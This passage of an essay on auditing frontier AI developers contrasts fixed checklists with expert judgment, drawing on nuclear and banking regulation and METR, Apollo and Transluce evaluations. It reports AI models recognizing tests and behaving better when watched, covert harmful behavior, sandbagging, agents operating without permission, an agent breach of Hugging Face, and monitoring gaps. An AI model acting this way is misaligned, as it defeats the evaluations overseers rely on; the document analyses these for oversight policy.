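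The forum could close these gaps by adding a few words, and Bak-Coleman could identify them only because the standard is written down. An evaluator who privately decided that her own conflicts were minor would be much harder to criticize. But some conflicts are hard to turn into checklist items. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't deal with the fear of losing future access, which affects every evaluator whom a developer might not invite back. He also notes that medical journals manage with a conflict policy of about one page, compared with 19 for AEF-1, so the forum might do better with fewer specific questions and one broad one about anything a reader could reasonably want to know.

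Bak-Coleman also describes a rule from medicine that would suit a field with few experts. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panelist with ties to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, an AI evaluator who used to work at a developer could help find weaknesses in its monitoring, where her inside knowledge is most useful and others can check the results. Colleagues who never worked there would make the final judgment about the company.

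## What fixed criteria miss and how they are gamed

A checklist can mislead even an honest auditor. Its criteria may be out of date, a company may meet them on paper without becoming any safer, or the auditor may stop noticing things that aren't on the list.

### Do checklists narrow an auditor's attention?

*Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* describes different uses of checklists in accounting firms. Auditors use some as reminders to look for weak internal controls and signs of possible fraud, and others to check that a company's accounts disclose everything the accounting standards require. Checklists suit disclosures fairly well because the standards already define what a company must disclose. Signs of fraud are harder to list because people who commit fraud try to avoid whatever auditors usually look for.

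Experiments, including well-known ones by Karen Pincus in 1989 and by Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright in 2004, have tested lists of fraud warning signs, or "red flags". In *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, a review of this literature, Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) note that people often interpret such experiments as evidence against checklists, because using one led to worse results than unaided judgment.

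One plausible reason is that a long column of "no" answers is reassuring. Suppose an auditor checks a list of 40 warning signs and finds only two: the finance director is under pressure to reach a profit target, and he can approve unusual transactions alone. Those two may be enough for a fraud, but the other 38 answers make the company look safe.

Boritz and Timoshenko think some of the criticism applies only to generic checklists that an individual auditor fills in and then interprets using their own judgment. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against a checklist written for a specific type of company, or against a scoring rule that combines the answers.

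*Fraud Risk Assessment* (Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two experiments in which a one-page narrative of a real fraud case, taken from the US securities regulator's enforcement records, produced better assessments of fraud risk than a traditional checklist. A narrative shows how several harmless-looking facts fit together, which a list doesn't. AI auditors could similarly read a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident before they visit another developer, though they might then look too hard for a repeat of it.

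### The nuclear regulator's switch to indicators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once relied heavily on judgment to grade power plants. For about two decades, it reviewed each plant every 18 to 24 months and assessed it in four to seven broad areas. Lochbaum (2014) recalls in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* that with so much material, it was easy to pick a few examples to support a preconceived opinion. In a 2000 report, the NRC admitted that its oversight had been "at times, overly subjective".

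The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it suspended its old reviews in late 1998 and adopted the Reactor Oversight Process in spring 2000. One aim was to make oversight more objective, "so subjective decisions and judgments are not central features", in the words of the NRC's *Final Report of the Pilot Program Evaluation Panel*. The others were to tie the regulator's actions clearly to a plant's performance and to focus on what affected safety most.

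Under the new process, plant owners report nearly two dozen indicators every quarter, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. The regulator gives each indicator and each of its own inspection findings a color, from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red. It then uses these colors to place the plant in one of five columns in a table called the Action Matrix, and the column determines how closely the plant is supervised. A plant that crosses no threshold gets only the baseline inspections (NRC, 2000).

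The change made plants much easier to compare. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) covers the ratings of operating reactors for every quarter from late 2000 to the end of 2023. Occasional reviews of broad areas could not have provided such a record. An advisory panel called the process a "notable improvement" after its first year (NRC 2001). Lochbaum served on the panel that evaluated the pilot and worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the regulator. He calls the process "less imperfect" than its predecessor.

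### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining that wasn't designed to hold the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

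The plant had received only green ratings under the new process. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains how this could happen. One indicator was the rate at which water leaked from the cooling system. The regulator allowed up to one gallon per minute from unidentified sources, a limit it had set in 1973 based on the measuring technology of the time.

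| Leakage | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| Regulator's limit for unidentified leaks | 1 |
| Highest level after mid-1998, mostly from a faulty valve | 0.8 |
| After the owner repaired the valve in 1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Usual level before mid-1998 | 0.06 or less |
| Leak that caused the cavity, as the owner later estimated | 0.025 |

The leak that corroded through the lid was one-fortieth of the limit. The total after the repair was also well within the limit, but at least two and a half times the plant's previous normal level. A criterion that compared each plant with its own past would have prompted the question years earlier. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly demand an explanation whenever the rate at which monitors block actions by the developer's agents doubles, even if the rate is still low.

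The new process also restricted inspectors' reports to problems of more than minor significance, which excluded leaks within the limit. Earlier reports had mentioned rust and deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, but later ones did not. The regulator also dropped a rarely used procedure for inspecting how plants controlled this kind of corrosion.

Expert reviews would not necessarily have caught the corrosion either. It had gone undetected for at least four years, so it probably began under the old system, which had also rated the owner a good performer. Inspectors stationed at the plant knew that staff had cleaned acid off the air coolers 28 times in under three years, but they didn't know what this could mean, and their managers were busy with plants that had worse reputations. The American regulator also hadn't adopted a better criterion already in use in France, which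 took the risk of cracks more seriously and required thorough inspections of reactor lids at every refueling.

The regulator then used its discretion badly. In 2001, after inspectors found large cracks at a South Carolina plant, it asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling. The regulator had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant it suspected of having a problem, so its staff borrowed guidance meant for license changes, which listed five safety principles but didn't specify how to weigh them. In September the staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five. The regulator drafted a shutdown order but eventually let the plant run until mid-February 2002.

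The regulator estimated that the delay added a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage, ten times the maximum in its guidance for relaxing safety limits. Officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had allowed higher risks elsewhere, but they hadn't documented their reasoning at the time. If the guidance had required a plant to meet four of the five principles, Davis-Besse would have had to close sooner. The regulator complained that a draft of the investigation was not balanced (NRC, 2004).

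### What the regulator changed

The regulator responded by adding criteria and widening inspections. It required owners to examine reactor lids more thoroughly and trained its inspectors to recognize this type of corrosion. It also told inspectors to read all of a plant's internal problem reports, look for trends, and search the previous five years for recurring faults. These instructions standardize the search, but inspectors still have to work out what the pattern means. GAO estimated that the new requirements would add at least 200 hours of inspection per reactor every year.

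The regulator was more reluctant to assess safety culture, meaning whether an organization puts safety ahead of production. Davis-Besse's owner had spent over a decade putting off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. The indicators didn't measure such attitudes directly, and the regulator argued that getting involved would amount to managing the plant, though it later relented. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing called Davis-Besse's green findings "entirely wrong" but noted that revisions to address safety culture were about to take effect. GAO (2006) concluded that oversight had improved but still needed refinement.

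So the regulator kept its thresholds and brought back some judgment. That seems to be the right lesson from Davis-Besse, where the leak went unnoticed under a fixed limit, but vague principles also allowed the plant to keep running.

### Risk estimates that banks make for themselves

Nobody at Davis-Besse needed to cheat to stay below the leakage limit. Companies that calculate their own results, as German banks began to do in 2007, have more opportunity to game a criterion.

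Regulators require banks to hold capital against their loans. Under the old rules, a bank needed the same amount for a loan to a risky company as for a loan to a safe one, which encouraged it to lend to the risky company and charge more interest. Basel II, the international rules that followed, let a bank estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement, so a lower estimate meant less capital.

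The rules were detailed. A bank had to show that it had used each of its risk models for at least three years, and supervisors had to approve each model before it counted. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks whose models supervisors approved at different times. A company might borrow from two banks when supervisors had approved the model covering its loan at only one of them. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but only the bank with the approved model could reduce its capital requirement by choosing a low number. For the same company in the same year, estimates from approved models were 22 to 29 percent lower than those from models not yet approved, which reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

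The estimates that counted were also lower than actual default rates, while the others didn't have this bias. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76 percent) more capital for these loans. They charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital and therefore had more to gain.

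This doesn't mean bankers falsified numbers, since the estimates for existing loans didn't suddenly fall when those loans moved to the new system. The problem was worst for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the models themselves less accurate, and compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to target it.

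The study is strong evidence that a company can satisfy elaborate criteria and still defeat their purpose. It doesn't favor expert judgment, though, because experts had reviewed and approved the models, and the gap between required capital and actual losses was wider under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, recommend simpler measures, such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of their risk. A simple measure would restore some of the old incentive to make risky loans, but banks would find it harder to manipulate.

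Frontier AI developers have a similar incentive when their own tests determine whether a model needs expensive safeguards. An auditor could look for an equivalent of the interest rates, meaning a judgment the company made about the same risk for another purpose. If a risk report describes a model as weak at hacking, but the company's security staff won't let anyone run it on the internal network, the company should have to explain the difference.

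### The limits of testing a finished model

In September 2026, Apollo Research gave three reasons why testing only the finished AI model isn't enough. Staff may use a model inside the company long before its public release, and a misaligned model could do serious harm there, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how people respond to alarming behavior. Finally, the model may recognize that it is being tested.

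Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, because it is becoming an embedded evaluator and wants developers to grant deeper access. But its points about timing and procedures are hard to dispute. They are mainly objections to an outdated criterion, since a new one could require tests at several stages of training and an inspection of the monitors. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn, but argues that outsiders could still build expertise on scheming by AI models if they studied several developers and such assessments became normal.

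A deeper problem arises when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because any evaluation assumes that a model's behavior in the test is informative about its behavior in use. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) gives an early example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly concluded that it was facing a test and decided not to misbehave. A good result would then reveal little about what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. A model could in effect game a test this way even if the company were honest.

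*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, describes signs of test recognition as rare in Claude 3.7 but much more common in some later experimental models. Hobbhahn also reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers reduced a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they raised it. This effect on behavior matters more than how often models recognize tests, because a model could recognize every test and still behave the same way.

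More recent but less dramatic evidence came in August 2026, when Transluce reported that models adapt to whoever they think is asking. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models.

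Expert investigators face the same difficulty if they rely on tests, but they can also turn to other evidence, such as training records and logs of real use. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* warns that evaluators currently lack the time and access they need. It also recommends that policymakers protect human-readable reasoning, since researchers have learned much of what they know about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) by reading it.

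### What it costs to keep criteria from going stale

Supporters of fixed criteria can propose revising them, keeping some secret, checking a random sample or adding new ones after an incident. These are good remedies, but each reduces the comparability that made fixed criteria attractive.

Revising the criteria makes scores harder to compare over time. The nuclear regulator's color ratings aren't directly comparable with the grades from its old reviews, so it is hard to tell which plants improved between the last grades and the first color ratings. An organization that scores AI developers could mostly avoid this problem by applying both the old and new criteria for a year, but it would have to do much of the scoring twice.

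Secrecy works best for test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, partly to protect the test sets they hold back. If a developer can train its model on the questions, a high score means little. But outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair, and scores from two evaluators with different secret tests aren't comparable. It makes little sense to hide a rule about how a company should behave, since the company couldn't follow it. An auditor could publish the rule without revealing which records she will inspect.

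Checking only a random sample of criteria adds luck to the result. Suppose two developers each meet 80 out of 100 criteria, and an auditor checks a separate random sample of 20 at each. The developers' scores would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Checking the same 20 at both would be fairer if developers tend to fail the same criteria, but the auditor would have to keep the selection secret until both had submitted their evidence.

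Auditors could also sample what a model does in ordinary use, when it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to find a way to do this. Steinhardt was unconvinced, because sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling also makes it harder to compare companies. If one company's customers mostly write software and another's mostly want companionship, a difference in recorded misbehavior may come from how the customers use the models.

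Updating criteria after incidents has a different weakness, because an incident has to happen before the criteria improve. GAO thought the changes after Davis-Besse had made severe corrosion of a reactor lid unlikely for some time, but warned that an unrelated failure could still occur. Updates can also make comparisons between developers unfair. A developer audited in March might pass, while a more careful one audited in June fails a criterion added in May.

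A sensible audit would keep a core of published criteria stable for several years and change the rest often. Readers could compare developers on the core, while auditors used the changing part to look for new dangers and gaming. If a developer's score on the core rose every year but its results on unfamiliar questions didn't improve, the developer would probably be learning the checklist rather than becoming safer.

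## Whether outsiders can check an expert's verdict: the AI assessments of 2025 and 2026

Anyone can recalculate a checklist score from the published answers. An expert's verdict is harder to check, because a reader has to see the evidence, trust that it is accurate and have some idea of what the expert left out. Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible. METR, where she works, produced many of the most detailed outside assessments of frontier developers in 2025 and 2026, so its reports are a good guide to how much a developer will let an evaluator publish.

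METR's access grew over this period, but its readers became less able to check its conclusions. In 2025 it reviewed an argument that Anthropic had mostly published. By late 2026 it was studying questions it could answer only with confidential data.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What the developer could withhold | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | Full and redacted drafts, written answers, interviews | Parts of its own report | Most of the argument |
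| May 2026 | The AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report | Unpublished passages, answers to questions | Internal tests and survey data | METR's criticism of the reasoning |
| May 2026 | Internal AI agents at four companies | The companies' strongest models, confidential information on how they used and monitored them | Any non-public information, or its whole participation | METR's tests of public models |
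| November 2026 | How fast Anthropic is improving its models | Internal scores and training data, about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | The benchmark analysis |

### When the developer writes the argument

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", because test results can mislead for reasons that only the developer knows. For example, the developer may have trained the model in a way that makes its written reasoning less honest. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading.

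The public never saw the full checklist. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, explained on LessWrong that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not intended as robust formal oversight. But keeping a checklist secret removes much of its benefit, because another evaluator can't put the same questions to Google and compare the answers.

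Two months later, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the company's evidence supported this conclusion. METR did not estimate the risk from scratch, so it could have missed a danger that Anthropic never considered.

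METR again asked for specific assurances, then followed up in writing and in interviews. One follow-up led Anthropic to discover that its staff had miscommunicated about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. This shows how checklists and expert judgment can work together. A standard question raised the subject, and Anthropic found the mistake because an expert wasn't satisfied with the answer.

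This review was fairly easy for outsiders to check, because Anthropic based its case mainly on information it also published. METR read the passages that Anthropic planned to withhold and commented on whether it should. For example, Anthropic argued partly that the new models resembled earlier ones, and it told METR how much the effective computing power used in training had increased. Readers had to trust METR on that point. On many others, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it warned that the process would not withstand a developer that tried to game it.

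In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. Anthropic hadn't yet published the changes in the second version. METR said it expected the public text to match the content of the version it had reviewed, and promised to update its review if any difference materially affected its opinion. It also published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see how Anthropic's revisions affected its opinion.

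METR's next review was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had assessed the danger from AI that automates AI research, partly by surveying employees about how they used its models. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions and framing were imprecise, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

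METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. A rubric would have to score whether a conclusion is correct separately from whether the report supports it. Otherwise, a company could get a low score despite being right, or a high score for a persuasive mistake. METR did something similar by assessing each major claim on three dimensions, one of which was whether the report provided adequate information.

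A reader can check the criticism of the survey by thinking about sample sizes and wording. METR's agreement with the conclusion is harder to check, because Anthropic's case relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the company only summarized. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to exclude that material from the report.

### Four companies and a silent exit

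METR did make its own assessment for the Frontier Risk Report, published later in May. It examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements.

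METR based its assessment on six main facts, grouped by the agents' means, motive and opportunity to do harm. It concluded that agents could plausibly have begun operating without permission on a small scale, but couldn't have made that operation very hard to stop. Someone who disagrees can at least identify which of the six facts they doubt or interpret differently.

A more serious obstacle for readers was that any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. In principle, a company could read METR's private report, dislike it and leave, and the public would never know it had taken part. Suppose six companies join such a project and the two with the worst results drop out. Readers see four companies with acceptable results and get too favorable an impression of the industry. Nothing suggests this happened in 2026, but readers cannot rule it out.

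METR could close this gap by announcing the participants on the first day. That rule would not restrict how METR judges the evidence, though some companies might refuse to join. METR said it let companies leave silently partly because its work depends on good relationships with them.

The same concern affected what METR wrote. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Most careful authors would drop such a claim, but an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. Readers can't check whether this happened without seeing the claims METR dropped. A fixed list of topics with a required finding on each would help, because readers could see when a finding was missing.

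METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Supporters of checklists want those comparisons, and METR was unusually well placed to make them because it had seen private information from all four companies. But the companies would have had another reason to withdraw if they had expected a ranking. METR stood by its conclusions and recommended clearer standards for what evaluators and the public should get to see.

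### An incident and a product launch

In August METR turned to the Hugging Face breach, conducting what it called a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. This was narrower than the full search for causes it had outlined in July, which would also have tested whether particular training runs encouraged the behavior. The breach had also become a political issue, and in September the chair of a House of Commons committee asked the British government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

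An incident is easier for outsiders to check than a general claim about risk. The victim of a hack usually has its own records, so Hugging Face could compare METR's account with what happened on its systems. METR's explanation of why the agents behaved as they did is harder to check, because it didn't publish its prompts or code.

Evaluators could face much tighter terms when assessing a model before its release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied. This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR (2026) discloses at the top of the page that METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

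Editing rights are worse for readers than redaction rights because a redaction leaves a gap that the evaluator can point out, whereas an edited sentence looks like any other. Readers of METR's disclosure know to be careful but not what changed, if anything did. Publishing the first draft alongside the final one would show any changes, except where the draft contained confidential information.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels its 2025 evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as done without any company's involvement. Because those developers let anyone download many of their models, other researchers can often repeat the tests. But such tests can't show how a company monitors its agents or what it is training next, so the evaluations that are easiest to check omit much of what an audit is meant to cover.

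### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's most ambitious assessment so far came out on November 5, 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. This matters because AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to notice and correct problems.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

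METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR still got more access than it expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

METR had to choose a criterion for measuring progress because there was no agreed one. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it could use the date most employees gained access, which outsiders normally don't know.

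| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

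Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but said they were very uncertain about that judgment. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause.

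METR also had to decide how much weight to give what employees told it. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up ten experiments in a day instead of one may still have to wait for computers to run them, and all ten may fail. A checklist item asking employees to estimate their speedup would have produced a precise but misleading number.

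METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. But AI might be closer to automating important parts of the research than METR thought. Models also increasingly get top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

### What the redactions leave for readers

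Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of what it saw but couldn't describe publicly includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can therefore check only the weaker part of the case. They can see that the benchmark analysis points to some acceleration, and that reasonable assumptions give anything from almost none to nearly a tripling, but not why most of the team settled on a doubling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as implying that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to present. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)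 That may be true, but readers who already trust METR will find it more convincing than those who don't.

The report's limited data on unreleased models were still useful. Those models' scores make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. That ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, because a second opinion is most valuable when the evidence is unclear. A single honest assessor would have been enough if the data had pointed clearly to one answer.

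METR's team was not unanimous, even though its members saw much the same evidence and talked to each other, so two separate teams might well have disagreed more. METR could publish each member's estimate without revealing anything confidential, and readers could then see how far the dissenters were from the majority.

Outsiders could also check some of the redacted evidence later. Anthropic showed forecasts of a future model's metrics to METR. It could also deposit them with a third party, who would publish them once that model was out of date. That would be too late for outsiders to act on the forecasts, but they could see how accurate the forecasts had been.

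Two other disclosures help readers decide how far to trust the report. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Under the rule that Brundage and colleagues propose, METR would assume the worst unless Anthropic could justify dropping the check. METR also disclosed that the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

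It's hard to guess which way any bias would run. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was about to go public. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also encourage regulators to intervene.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is partly commercial, but it is also about safety for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

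A House of Commons committee has asked to see the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report. On December 4, Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, while broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy of the unredacted report by December 11.

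Byrne's distinction is a good one. A fact that would help a competitor if published won't do so if only a committee and its advisers read it and keep it secret. But the committee would need advisers who understood the evidence, and the public would then have to trust those advisers as well as METR.

### Would a fixed threshold have settled the argument?

On the same day as the acceleration assessment, METR published its review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. Anthropic released that report on August 14, and it covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and Anthropic disagreed.

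The wording of the August report was part of the problem. Its public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

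Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference, so this is a point in favor of expert reviewers. It also suggests that a number alone doesn't prevent disputes. Suppose the threshold were simply a doubling in the rate of progress. Applied to METR's main benchmark estimate from October, different versions of that rule would give different answers:

| Rule | Result | Crossed? |
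|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The best estimate rounds to 2 | 1.9 | Yes |
| The top of the confidence interval is at least 2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| The bottom of the confidence interval is at least 2 | 1.5 | No |
| The part due to AI is at least 2 | About 1.7 | No |

The last row uses METR's guess that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

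So a company could double its rate of progress without crossing a threshold that counted only AI's contribution. The rule would also have to specify which index to use, which models to include and which earlier period to compare them with, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices.

A detailed rule would still have been useful if Anthropic had adopted it in advance. The company couldn't have chosen a convenient interpretation after seeing the result, and METR could have checked the calculation. For an early warning, it makes sense to use the top of the interval, because a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed warning. Using the top also gives the company a reason to measure more precisely, since a wider interval sets off the alarm sooner. If the rule used the bottom, the company could delay the alarm by measuring less precisely.

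Other fixed criteria would have worked badly. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning they could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A threshold based on those tests would have needed replacing just as the question became urgent. In November, Cotra judged from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

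### The terms for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding evaluators in a company changes what they can see, but what readers can learn depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. According to the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15 gives six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Accenture and SecureBio also evaluate Anthropic, but with less access and more limited rights to publish.

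OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. It gives each one access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
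|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Close to that of the company's own risk team | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Evaluation paid for by Anthropic | Less than METR | More limited rights |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
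| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one large training run; a further test of monitoring under discussion | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |
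| Transluce at OpenAI | An agreed scope | What the evaluation needs | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to an audit, because the people who read its findings are mainly those whose work it examines. Its help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little to check.

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week in October, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

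This rule turns some soft information into statements that readers can hold OpenAI to, an advantage over an anonymous interview. But it will probably keep out impressions that no company would formally confirm, such as a sense that staff are afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, but only Apollo and OpenAI will know the reason for a particular request.

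METR's agreement with OpenAI specifies which training run METR will examine, but lets METR set its own priorities and decide what to search for within the agreed access. The run is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, so readers don't have to worry that OpenAI picked one it knew was harmless. Problems in smaller runs are outside the scope.

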